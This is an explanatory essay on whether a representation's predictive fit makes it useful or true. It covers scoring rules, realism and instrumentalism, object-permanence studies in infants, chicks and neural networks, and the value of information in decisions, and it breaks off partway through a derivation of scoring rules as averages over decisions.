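# Does Predictive Fit Make a Representation Better, and Does It Make It True?

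## What does it mean for one representation to fit the world better than another?

In epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, a representation is an internal state or an external model that stands for some part of the world and guides prediction or action. Examples include a street map, a weather forecast, and whatever goes on in a dog's head while it waits at the hole where a rabbit disappeared. People, animals and machines that represent the world more accurately usually predict and act better. The standard example is object persistence, the assumption that a thing continues to exist, with a location and properties, while nobody perceives it. Philosophers disagree about why accuracy helps, and about whether this benefit gives anyone a reason to think that an accurate representation is true of a world that exists independently of us.

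Almost anything can serve as a representation. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) gives the example of someone who arranges a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table to show the locations of the Lithuanian cities Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The pepper mill stands for Kaunas only during that conversation. On Pesonen's account, the arrangement is a map because somebody can draw conclusions about Lithuania from it. Those conclusions can be right or wrong. If the host puts the mug on the wrong side of the pepper mill, a guest who relies on the map to get from Kaunas to Klaipėda will drive away from the coast instead of towards it.

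A world model does more than a map because it is a representation we can use to work out what will probably happen next, including after each possible action. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) describes fruit growers who can spray their trees with water when a freeze threatens. A grower who expects a freeze tonight, and knows what it does to sprayed and unsprayed trees, has a small world model, because she can compare the likely results of spraying and not spraying before the freeze comes. The psychologist Kenneth Craik conjectured in 1943 that organisms carry small-scale models of external reality and their own possible actions in their heads, and Pesonen traces modern research on mental models back to him.

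### Measuring fit

Predictive fit is how closely a representation's predictions match what people later observe, in cases not used to build it. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't show that it was wrong. Testing probabilistic forecasts like this one requires many days of forecasts and outcomes, and a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome.

The logarithmic score is one such rule. It gives each forecast a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster assigned to what then happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome probability 1 loses nothing. One who gave it 0.01 loses 4.605, and one who declared it impossible has an infinite loss. Take days of a kind on which it rains 80% of the time, and three forecasters who each repeat the same number every day:

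| Forecast probability of rain | Loss on a wet day | Loss on a dry day | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The averages weight the wet days by 0.8 and the dry days by 0.2. The forecaster at 0.95 has a lower loss than the forecaster at 0.8 on four days out of five but a higher average loss, because the loss on each dry day is nearly 3. The forecaster at 0.8 has the lowest average loss of the three, 0.500. No single probability, used every day, would give a lower average, because some days are wet and others are dry. The measure of misfit is therefore the excess over that minimum, which is 0.140 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.193 for the one who always gives even odds. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the minimum the entropy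 and the excess the divergence.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score when she states the probability she believes. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the loss were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80% would expect to lose 0.32 if she forecast 80%, but only 0.20 if she forecast 100%. She would do best to exaggerate, so her score would no longer measure how well her beliefs fit the weather.

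Every proper scoring rule ranks the right probabilities first in expectation, but two proper rules can rank the other forecasts differently. The Brier score, another proper rule, squares the distance between forecast and outcome. On the same days as before, a forecaster who always says 0.99 has a lower average Brier loss than one who always says 0.5, 0.196 against 0.250. But her average logarithmic loss is higher, 0.929 against 0.693, because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and that the choice of rule has to depend on the application. So "fits better" has a clear meaning when one of the two representations gives the right probabilities. When both are somewhat wrong, as they nearly always are in practice, it means fitting better under a particular scoring rule.

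Fit has to be measured on new cases because anyone can fit old ones. A table listing the weather on every past date would have no loss over those dates, but it would give no forecast for tomorrow. The same thing happens less obviously whenever someone tunes a model to a record. Suppose a forecaster has a record of ten days, nine of them wet, and chooses 0.9 as the probability of rain because no other number has a lower loss over those days. Her loss on the record is 0.325, while the correct forecast of 0.8 would have lost 0.362. On later days, her average loss is 0.545 and the correct forecast's is 0.500. She could not have learned from the record alone that 0.8 was the better forecast.

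Predictive fit also depends on which new cases come up. The essay *Don't Believe Wrong Things* uses the example of the flat Earth, which was a good model until somebody asked whether a ship that kept sailing west would come home from the east. For laying out a field or walking to the next town, the flat and round models give practically the same predictions. A representation that predicts very well over one range of cases may predict very badly a little way outside it.

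### Five claims about a representation that fits

Now grant that a representation has excellent predictive fit over a wide range of new cases. Here are five things one might go on to claim about it, each stronger than the last:

1. The representation predicts well.
2. It helps its owner reach goals.
3. Its structure matches the world's: the distinctions it draws are distinctions in the world, and the relations between its parts hold between the things those parts stand for.
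4. Its account of unobserved things is true.
5. Those things exist independently of any mind.

Moving from the top of this list to the bottom takes four steps. They are easy to miss, and each requires a premise that could be false.

Predicting well and reaching goals involve two different kinds of rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a bookcase against the wall has an epistemic problem, which becomes an instrumental one when he goes over to get a book. Meteorologists make much the same distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's quality, which is its match with the observations, from its value, which is the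 benefit that decision makers get from using it. He adds that the relation between them is not linear, and that value may not always increase with quality if the measure of quality is too crude.

Hail shows how quality can come without value. Severe thunderstorm warnings generally give less than an hour's notice, Doswell and Brooks observe, and a farmer can do very little for the crops in that time. The decision that she can make is whether to buy hail insurance, and for that she needs to know how often hail falls in her district, which a better warning for this afternoon does not tell her. Their other example goes the opposite way. A forecaster who is always wrong, promising rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one, would be extremely useful to anyone who prepared for the reverse. (A cynic could object that the forecast together with the habit of reversing it is a representation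 with perfect fit. That seems right, and it means that the value lies in the information a user can extract, whatever the forecast's face value.)

A representation can also score well on fit without being useful because of how fit is measured. If a weather service measures its accuracy by the share of freezes it warned about, it can reach 100% by issuing a warning every night, and a grower who sprays every night will pay for spraying she didn't need. Better fit therefore makes a representation more useful to its owner only if she can act on the predictions and the measure gives heavy weight to the mistakes that harm her most.

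Usefulness in turn does not guarantee matching structure. If the grower replaced her forecast with a buzzer that sounded on exactly those nights when spraying is worth the expense, nothing could serve her better for that one decision. But the buzzer has only two states, far fewer than the atmosphere, and nothing in it corresponds to wind, cloud or the temperature at dawn. Pesonen holds that a model with no part corresponding to anything real could still, in principle, represent its target if it supported useful inferences about it. He also concedes that in practice a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing something important, such as the target's causal structure. Inferring matching structure from usefulness requires a premise of this sort, which is most plausible for a representation that has to serve many different purposes, unlike the buzzer, which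 can't help the grower decide when to pick the fruit.

Even if a representation's structure matches the world's, it may not reveal what the things with that structure are. Physicists developed the Ising model to study ferromagnetism, and social scientists have since used it to study how opinions form. If people in a town adopted their neighbours' opinions in the pattern the model describes, its structure would match both the town and a magnet. As Pesonen notes, the formal properties of such a model leave entirely open which system it describes. A reader who concluded that the townspeople contained magnets would have the right structure but a false belief about what produced it. To get from matching structure to a true account of unobserved things, we need some reason beyond the pattern itself to think that the things are as described.

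The remaining claim is about minds. An account of unobserved things could be true even if those things depend on minds. Many philosophers hold this kind of view about colour. They agree that there are red tomatoes but also think, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains, that nothing would have been coloured if no sentient creatures had ever evolved. Some anti-realists hold a similar view about everything. They accept that the objects we talk about exist but reject the notion that anything could exist independently of minds. Ruling out their view requires a premise about what existence involves, and it is hard to see how a prediction could supply one.

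Believing that the world is independent of us also does not make our other beliefs about it accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of medieval thinkers, who were convinced that the nature of the cosmos did not depend on what anyone thought about it, but were wrong in most of their beliefs about it.

### Three roles for predictive fit

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how predictive fit relates to truth. They hold three positions, and many of their misunderstandings come from confusing one with another.

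The most familiar answer treats fit as evidence of truth. If a detective's theory predicts where the weapon will turn up and the police find it there, everyone grows more confident that the theory is true. On this view, predictive success is a sign of truth but distinct from it. Yudkowsky offers as a useful generalization that true models "usually" predict experiments better than false ones, and the qualification is important. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a false representation would have been to do equally well. If a rival theory would have led the police to the same spot, finding the weapon there favours neither theory.

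Realists generally want fit to play this role. Realism is the view that the things a representation describes exist independently of us and are roughly as described. In science, this means taking talk of electrons and other theoretical entities at face value, as the paper *What Is Scientific Realism?* puts it, and treating it as true, approximately true, or at least a genuine attempt at truth. Someone can be a realist about the world in general and still doubt that science describes it correctly.

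A second position, instrumentalism, holds that we should judge theories as tools for prediction, not as true or false descriptions. An instrumentalist can care as much as a realist about the difference between a loss of 0.500 and one of 0.640, and can agree that good predictions help people get what they want. But she does not take the success of a theory about electrons as a reason to say anything about what electrons are like.

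The third position is that truth consists in predictive fit, or in success more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) gives two classic pragmatist versions. William James proposed to define truth in terms of utility, and C. S. Peirce held that true beliefs are those that people will accept at the end of inquiry. *Don't Believe Wrong Things* says more plainly that a model is true when its predictions and prohibitions match observable reality. If this is correct, a model that predicts perfectly is true, and no further evidence is needed to show that it is. But two models that agree about everything observable would then both be true, even if they give incompatible accounts of what can't be observed.

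## Why does it pay to treat objects as lasting while unseen?

In a thought experiment, a screen stands on a table, and in half of the trials someone rolls a ball behind it from the left. A few seconds later, a ball comes out on the right in 95% of those trials and in 5% of the others, because balls occasionally get stuck and stuck balls occasionally work loose. Just before a ball might appear, two observers each give a probability that one will.

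When they make their forecasts, the scene looks the same in every trial, a screen with nothing on either side. An observer who uses only what is visible must therefore give the same forecast every time. Balls come out in half of all trials, so her best forecast is 0.5, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.693. The other observer keeps track of the hidden ball, so she can forecast 0.95 if she saw one go in and 0.05 if she didn't. Her loss is 0.051 in 95% of trials and 2.996 in the rest, which averages 0.199, less than a third of the first observer's loss.

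She does this well only because she assumes that hidden things usually last, which allows for exceptions. If she were certain that every hidden ball comes out, the first stuck ball would ruin her score.

### What the better predictor has to store

To predict whether a ball will come out, the observer has to remember just one fact, that a ball went in. She could even treat this as a bare rule, "ball in, ball out", and have no opinion about what is behind the screen in the meantime. Her loss would still be 0.199. (Whether the ball really exists while nobody sees it is a further question, which her score leaves open.)

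The bare rule stops being enough when she also has to predict the moment. Suppose the screen is 60 centimetres wide and balls roll at either 20 or 30 centimetres per second, equally often. Slow balls reappear after three seconds and fast ones after two. An observer who remembers only that a ball went in must split her forecast evenly between the two moments, which costs her another 0.693 whenever a ball appears. To avoid that loss she needs a stored variable for the ball's position and speed, and she has to keep updating it while she sees nothing:

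new position = old position + speed × time elapsed

For a slow ball this gives 20 centimetres after one second, 40 after two and 60 after three. The edge of the screen is at 60 centimetres, so she predicts that the ball will appear after three seconds.

*Prediction of Disocclusion Implies Representation of Invisible Objects* argues that predicting when a hidden object will reappear requires a representation of it. No information about the object arrives while it is hidden, so the representation has to begin beforehand. It has to carry properties such as position, velocity and shape, and it has to interact with information about the screen to determine when the object should come back into view. When a hidden object belongs to a group whose other members are visible, their motion can change how people perceive the hidden one to be moving. A timer started at the moment of disappearance could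 do some of the representation's job, but it couldn't be redirected partway through as a stored position and direction can.

The stored variable is also useful for more than the original forecast. The observer can use the same position to work out where to look if someone lifts the screen, where to reach for the ball, and whether a second ball rolled in from the other side would hit it. With bare rules, she would have to learn each of these separately.

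### Babies and the drawbridge

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies younger than about nine months do not assume that objects last while unseen. His evidence was that if someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a younger baby won't lift the cloth to get it, although she can lift cloths and grasp toys. But getting the toy requires doing one thing so that she can do another, and babies start combining actions in this way at around the same age. A younger baby might know where the toy is but not how to get it.

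Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided this problem by measuring how long babies looked. Each baby first watched a flat screen swing up and away from her, like a drawbridge, through a full 180 degrees. This was repeated until she lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it, and showed two events in turn. In the possible event, the screen swung 120 degrees, stopped where the box stood, and came back. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, apparently through the box, and came back to reveal the box intact.

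The design sets the baby's memory of the box against her preference for novelty. If she had lost track of the box, she should have looked longer at the shorter, unfamiliar swing than at the full swing, which she had just watched until she was bored. Instead, the 21 babies, who were about five months old, looked reliably longer at the full swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. Another 22 babies saw the same two swings with the box off to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference.

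Two later experiments used the same idea. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the finding to younger babies, but *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) did not reproduce it. The table gives average looking times in seconds after babies had got used to the full swing with no box.

| Experiment | Babies and set-up | Full swing | Shorter swing |
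|---|---|---|---|
| Baillargeon | 4½ months, box in the way | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| Baillargeon | 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Baillargeon | 3½ to 4 months, quick to lose interest, box in the way | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Baillargeon | 3½ to 4 months, slow to lose interest, box in the way | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| Bogartz and colleagues | 5½ months, box in the way | 13.9 | 18.7 |

Baillargeon found no effect when she analysed the youngest babies together. It appeared only when she separated those who had lost interest quickly from the rest. Dividing a sample after seeing the data is risky because some subgroup will often show an effect by chance, so she repeated the experiment with 24 new babies. Those who lost interest quickly again looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one, for 22.0 seconds against 14.2.

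Bogartz and colleagues think the looking times reveal nothing about hidden objects. Babies who have finished taking in an event tend to prefer something new, but those who haven't finished often prefer to see it again. In the original design, the impossible event also had the familiar swing, so a baby might have looked at it longer because she hadn't finished taking it in. To separate the two explanations, they familiarized three groups of twelve babies with different events, including the impossible one, and then tested every baby on four. They modelled each looking time as a baseline plus adjustments for a change in the swing, a change in whether there was a box, and whether the event was impossible. Impossibility explained essentially nothing (p = 0.92). Among the twelve babies who saw the original sequence, five preferred the familiar swing and seven the new one, and only the five looked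 longer at the impossible event. Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, used animated versions with 48 older babies and also found no evidence that impossibility mattered.

The results from Baillargeon's control group count against this explanation. In Bogartz and colleagues' model, a preference for the familiar swing adds the same amount of looking whether or not there is a box. The babies who saw no box should then also have preferred the full swing, but they looked at the two swings almost equally. With twelve babies in a group, chance could explain this, and it could also explain the failure to reproduce the original result. The drawbridge experiments alone don't settle whether babies of this age keep track of hidden objects.

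Other methods make it more likely that babies treat unseen objects as lasting. The lecture notes *Permanence* describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which four-month-olds looked longer when a wide object disappeared behind a screen too narrow to hide it. The experiment had no earlier phase in which the babies could have become bored. The notes also report that babies of nine to twelve weeks begin to anticipate that an object that has passed behind a screen will reappear. This is closest to the ball example because the baby is predicting with her eyes, although a follower of Piaget could reply that her eyes are only continuing a movement they had already begun.

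Even if young babies assume that objects last, they still make mistakes about hidden objects. Baillargeon reports in a later review that babies of two and a half months recognize that a hidden object continues to exist but are poor at predicting when it should be hidden. Moore and Meltzoff (1999), in *New findings on object permanence*, found that whether babies of 10 to 14 months search for an object depends on how it was hidden, which suggests that the ability doesn't develop all at once.

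None of this shows where the assumption comes from. Baillargeon left open whether babies are born with it or born with a way of learning it from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. By three and a half months, a baby has had plenty of chances to make such observations.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Chicks, unlike babies, can be raised without ever seeing one thing pass behind another. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, shown on display walls. They served the food as loose grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep a fixed shape as an object does. Chicks become attached to a moving object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it, so where a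 chick waits when the object goes behind a screen suggests where it expects the object to be.

Eight of the chicks spent their first four days watching one object move around an otherwise empty virtual room, so they never saw anything hidden. In one test after that, the object moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than near the other. In a harder test, one of the screens slid over to cover the object and then returned to its place with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chicks still favoured the correct screen.

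The main experiment used eight other chicks. Four grew up in a natural virtual world, where an object that went behind a screen was always there when the screens came down. The other four grew up in an unnatural one, where the object was always behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. The two worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events over four days. If chicks learned from experience where to find hidden objects, those in the unnatural world should have come to wait at the opposite screen.

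The screens stayed up throughout the tests. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind. Over the full two minutes, the preference was statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.02 in the natural world and 0.03 in the unnatural one). Four chicks in each world is a small sample, but with about 1,660 trials per chick, there is little doubt about what these particular birds did.

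The assumption fitted the unnatural world badly. An observer there who gave a 95% probability to the screen that the object went behind would have a log loss of 2.996 on every trial. Her loss would be 0.693 if she gave each screen 50%, and almost zero once she had learned the rule of that world.

The result shows that an animal can keep assuming that objects last while unseen despite thousands of counterexamples and no supporting examples, at least over its first days of life. Together with the results from chicks that never saw anything hidden, it also shows that an animal need not learn this assumption from its own experience of hidden objects. Wood and colleagues suggest that the assumption may form in the egg. Before hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina in compact patches that move along continuous paths, and the developing brain could learn from these what objects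 are like. Learning might then slow or stop after a critical period, which would protect what the brain had learned. Natural selection could also have shaped the assumption over many generations of birds living where hidden objects stayed in place.

Experience still has some influence. Wood and colleagues report that chicks develop impaired object permanence if they grow up watching an object that visibly jumps from place to place. In the unnatural world, the object jumped only while out of sight and moved smoothly whenever the chicks could see it. Those chicks may have needed to see smooth motion to develop object permanence, even though they ignored what happened behind the screens.

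It is also unclear how much the chicks were predicting. The researchers measured where the chicks stood, and a chick might wait where it last saw its companion without forecasting anything. The blog post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* speculates that an innate circuit in the brainstem marks places worth approaching and leaves the mark where the object disappeared. Such a circuit would produce sensible behaviour only in a world where things don't teleport. That assumption would be built into the circuit, so the chick would not need to represent it as a belief.

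On either interpretation, how strongly a creature expects something is poor evidence that the expectation fits its world. The chicks in the unnatural world behaved almost exactly like the others, even though their expectation was wrong every time.

### Networks that learn to predict hidden scenes

A computer simulation can start with a learner that has no assumptions about objects. Schlesinger and Young (2003), in *Examining the Role of Prediction in Infants' Physical Knowledge*, trained a small neural network on an animated version of another of Baillargeon's experiments. In the training scene, a car rolled down a ramp, passed behind a screen and came out on the other side. The network received the animation one frame at a time, as a grid of 300 pixels, and had to predict the next frame. It was recurrent, meaning that part of its internal activity fed back into it at the next step, so it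 could carry information forward while the car was hidden. After 300 showings it predicted the scene well, with an average squared error of about 0.014 per pixel.

Schlesinger and Young then tested the network on two new scenes. In both, the screen rose to reveal a box and came down again, and the car rolled behind it and reappeared as usual. The box stood clear of the track in the possible scene, but in the impossible scene it stood on the track, where it should have blocked the car. The network's error was 0.015 for the possible scene and 0.019 for the impossible one. Baillargeon's babies had looked longer at the impossible scene, so the network seemed to have reproduced their reaction after learning only to predict.

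But in the impossible scene the box also came into view earlier and stayed in view longer. When Schlesinger and Young moved the car's path so that this was true of the possible scene instead, the possible scene now produced the larger error, 0.019 compared with 0.015 for the impossible one. Babies tested with a similar arrangement had still looked longer at the impossible scene. The network had learned to predict its training sequence, and its error rose when unfamiliar pixels appeared. It failed to generalize to what happens when a solid object blocks a hidden car's path.

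The network's failure is unsurprising, since nothing ever blocked the car during training. Schlesinger and Young suggest building in some knowledge of solid objects or first training the network on cars that approach obstacles in plain view. Their result supports the suspicion about looking times, because a system with no grasp of solidity produced the "right" reaction in one version of the test.

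More recent networks handle the gap itself much better. Becker, Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Object Permanence from Videos*, built one that keeps a separate record of the position and appearance of each object in a video. At each step it combines what it observes with what it had predicted:

current estimate = *α* × observation + (1 − *α*) × prediction

The network learns to set *α* for each object. When *α* is zero, it uses only its prediction and not the image, as the observer in the ball example does while the ball is behind the screen. In the test videos, objects were out of sight for an average of a quarter of their time in the scene. The network kept track of 96.6% of the objects it had been following before they disappeared, compared with 7.4% for a version without the internal loop that carries predictions forward.

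### When persistence predicts badly

Becker and colleagues also tested their network on scenes in which an object went behind a screen and vanished. The network's prediction error rose when the object did not reappear. Its estimate of the object's position then tended to stay behind the screen until the screen fell over and revealed nothing there, and the error rose again. The network had not been trained on scenes in which an object disappeared for good, so it had not learned to predict this.

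Many everyday predictions about unseen objects fail, and they fail in different ways. A mouse that runs behind a sofa still exists, but anyone who assumes it kept the same speed and direction will look for it in the wrong place. A soap bubble that drifts behind a curtain has probably burst. An ice cube left behind a cereal box in a warm kitchen loses its shape as it melts, but the water is still on the counter.

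Suppose that an ice cube in that kitchen lasts an hour in only 5% of cases. Someone who treats it like the ball, and is 95% confident that it will still be there, has an average loss of 2.849. If she forgot about the ice and said 50%, her loss would be only 0.693. But someone who remembers the ice and knows how quickly it melts will forecast 5% and lose 0.199, the same as the observer who kept track of the ball. Remembering the hidden object helps as much here as it did with the ball, but the rule for updating the memory is different. "It stays as it was" is a good rule only for things that change slowly compared with the time they spend hidden.

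Babies may distinguish some of these cases early. Baillargeon and colleagues describe work by the psychologist T. G. R. Bower in which seven-week-olds responded differently to an object that a screen gradually covered and one that gradually dissolved in plain view. They add that the babies might have found the dissolving object unfamiliar, since things in a nursery often pass behind one another and almost never dissolve. Either way, seeing how the ice cube disappears would not be enough to predict the puddle, because the cube goes behind the cereal box just as a ball would. The viewer also has to know what it is made of.

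## Why do accurate beliefs lead to better choices, and when do they not?

The observer who kept track of the hidden ball scored better than her rival, but nothing else depended on her forecast. For someone who has to act, a better forecast is worth something when it changes what she does, and how much depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

Suppose a flood may have destroyed a bridge on a traveller's route, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is intact. If she tries to cross and it is intact, she gains 10 units of utility, decision theorists' measure of how much a person values an outcome. If it is destroyed, she loses 30. A detour yields 0. Her expected utility from trying to cross is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so she takes the detour.

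Someone coming the other way offers her a report. If his reports are always right, she will cross when he says "intact" and take the detour when he says "out". She gains 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the report is worth 5. If he is right 80% of the time, whether the bridge is intact or out, hearing "intact" raises her probability that the bridge is intact to 0.8. Crossing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. She hears "intact" half the time, so the report is worth 1. If he is right 70% of the time, crossing after hearing "intact" is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so she takes the detour whatever he says and the report is worth nothing.

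The 70% report improves her predictions, lowering her average logarithmic loss from 0.693 to 0.611. But crossing is worthwhile only if the bridge has more than a 75% chance of being intact, and the report moves her from 50% to either 70% or 30%, so it never changes her choice. Adding a second 70% report could change it. If the two reporters make mistakes independently and both say "intact", the probability rises to about 84%, and the pair of reports is worth 1.1 even though either one alone is worth nothing.

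### Free evidence

None of these reports had negative value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds in general. Judged by the agent's own probabilities, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers her expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change her choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about a horse called Eclipse. We can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given that the champion jockey is riding him, or given that fact and many others. According to the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, both numbers are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second.

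The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the evidence, the agent picks one act and is stuck with it whatever the evidence would have shown. With it, she can pick the best act for each possible result:

Σ P(result) × max EU(act given result) ≥ max Σ P(result) × EU(act given result)

Here P is her probability, EU is expected utility, each sum runs over the possible results, and each maximum is over the available acts. With the 80% report, crossing has an expected utility of 2 after "intact" and −22 after "out", and the detour always has 0. The left side is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. On the right side, always crossing gives −10 and always taking the detour gives 0, so the maximum is 0. The left side can't be smaller than the right because she can always ignore the report. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize total income. Giving each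 state the tax regime that suits it best can't produce less total income than imposing a single regime on all.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses a geometric version of the argument. We can plot the traveller's best expected utility against her probability that the bridge is intact. The graph is flat at 0 up to a probability of 0.75, then rises in a straight line to 10. It is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Evidence moves her to new probabilities whose average is the old one, and on a convex graph the average height of the new points is at least the height of the old point. The 70% report moves her only along the flat part, where her best expected utility stays at 0.

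Good's theorem concerns the gain an agent expects given her own probabilities, which can differ from what she actually gains. Suppose the traveller thinks a stranger is right 90% of the time, when he is actually right 60% of the time. She expects his report to be worth 3, but if she crosses whenever he says "intact", she will lose 3 on average. Listening to him is rational by Good's theorem, but it can still leave her worse off. To conclude that she will actually do better, we have to assume that her probabilities are accurate. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated Good in 1931, gave an argument of this kind. In Torsell's reconstruction, a bettor with more evidence will in fact gain at least as much as she would have with less, provided her probabilities match the actual frequencies.

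Even accurate probabilities can hurt someone who uses them badly. A traveller who crosses whenever the bridge is more likely than not to be intact will take the detour if she has no report. With the 70% report, she crosses half the time and loses 1 on average. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can hurt a person who follows a fixed rule if and only if her expected loss is not a concave function of her probabilities. The loss from always choosing the best act is concave, so more informative data cannot hurt Good's agent.

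The theorem also requires that the agent expect to update her beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory and then choose the best act in light of them. Looking at the evidence must not change anything that the success of her acts depends on, and her probabilities must be precise. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that the theorem fails for agents who will say only that the probability lies within a range, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

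Ahmed and Salow dispute a less obvious condition, that the agent can always tell what she has learned. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if it is at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. She does not know that this is exactly what she learned, or she could work out that the hand was at 52. Suppose she can buy a bet on an odd number or a bet on an even one, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she rightly buys neither. After looking, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so she buys the bet on odd and loses. She would likewise buy the losing bet wherever the hand pointed. The case depends on her treating the three positions as equally likely. If the glance made her 80% confident of the middle one, she would buy the winning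 bet.

### More information and better information

Good's theorem shows that a report is at least as good as no report, but not which of two reports to prefer. Blackwell began to answer that question in 1951 and completed the answer in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source is at least as good as another for every decision and every starting belief if and only if the second is a degraded version of the first. This means that someone could produce the second source's reports by randomly altering the first's, without checking the world again.

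For example, a clerk who takes the reports that are right 80% of the time and reverses one in six at random produces reports that are right 70% of the time. No one could have a reason to prefer the clerk's version. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) points out that this half of the theorem is easy to prove, because anyone who has the original reports could scramble them herself. The converse, which is much harder to prove, is that if neither source is a degraded version of the other, each will be better for some decision.

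Three witnesses to the state of the bridge illustrate this. Each of them is right 80% of the time overall.

| Witness | Says "intact" when it is intact | Says "intact" when it is out | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| Cautious | 60% | 0% | 3 |
| Hopeful | 100% | 40% | 0 |

The cautious witness is the most useful to the traveller because when he says the bridge is intact, she can be certain that it is. The hopeful witness is useless to her because when he says the bridge is intact, the probability that it is intact is only 71%. But for a repair crew that gains 10 by going out to a broken bridge and loses 30 by going out to an intact one, the hopeful witness would be worth 3 and the cautious one nothing.

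The cautious and hopeful witnesses provide the same amount of information as measured in information theory, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A source that provides more information can even be less useful for a particular choice than one that provides less. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, consider a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and list every way of grouping them. The table shows three of these groupings, and its last three columns give the best possible accuracy at naming the left digit, naming the right digit, and saying whether the two differ.

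| States that the representation distinguishes | Bits kept | Left digit | Right digit | Whether they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01} from {10, 11} | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| {00, 10} from {01} from {11} | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| All four | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The representation in the second row merges 00 with 10. Half the time the state is 01 or 11, and the representation identifies it exactly, which takes two bits. The other half of the time it only narrows the state to 00 or 10, which takes one bit, so the average is 1.5 bits. In those cases the agent has to guess the left digit, and she is right half the time. She is always right in the other cases, so she scores 75%. The representation in the first row keeps only one bit, but that bit is the left digit, which the task requires.

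The 1-bit representation does better on the left digit because it keeps a distinction that the 1.5-bit representation has lost, not because throwing away information helps. It already allows the best possible score on that task, and adding distinctions to it would never lower that score. If the agent had to do all three tasks equally often, she would average 67% with the 1-bit representation and 83% with the 1.5-bit one.

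### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

People usually acquire beliefs before they know which decisions will depend on them. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She may use that belief to decide whether to take an umbrella, whether to drive or walk, or whether to accept a bet. She can judge how good the belief is by averaging the losses she would incur by acting on it across all the decisions she might face.

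The calculation is simple if each decision is a choice between acting and not acting. Every such decision has a threshold *t*, the probability of rain above which it is right to act. We can measure the costs so that failing to act when it rains costs 1 − *t* and acting when it stays dry costs *t*. Someone with belief *x* acts in every decision whose threshold is below *x*. If it rains, her mistakes are the decisions with thresholds above *x*. If it stays dry, they are the ones with thresholds below it. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight of decisions with threshold *t*, which reflects how common they are and how much is at stake. Then her total losses are:

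loss if it rains = ∫ (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*, from *x* to 1

loss if it stays dry = ∫ *t* *w*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *x*

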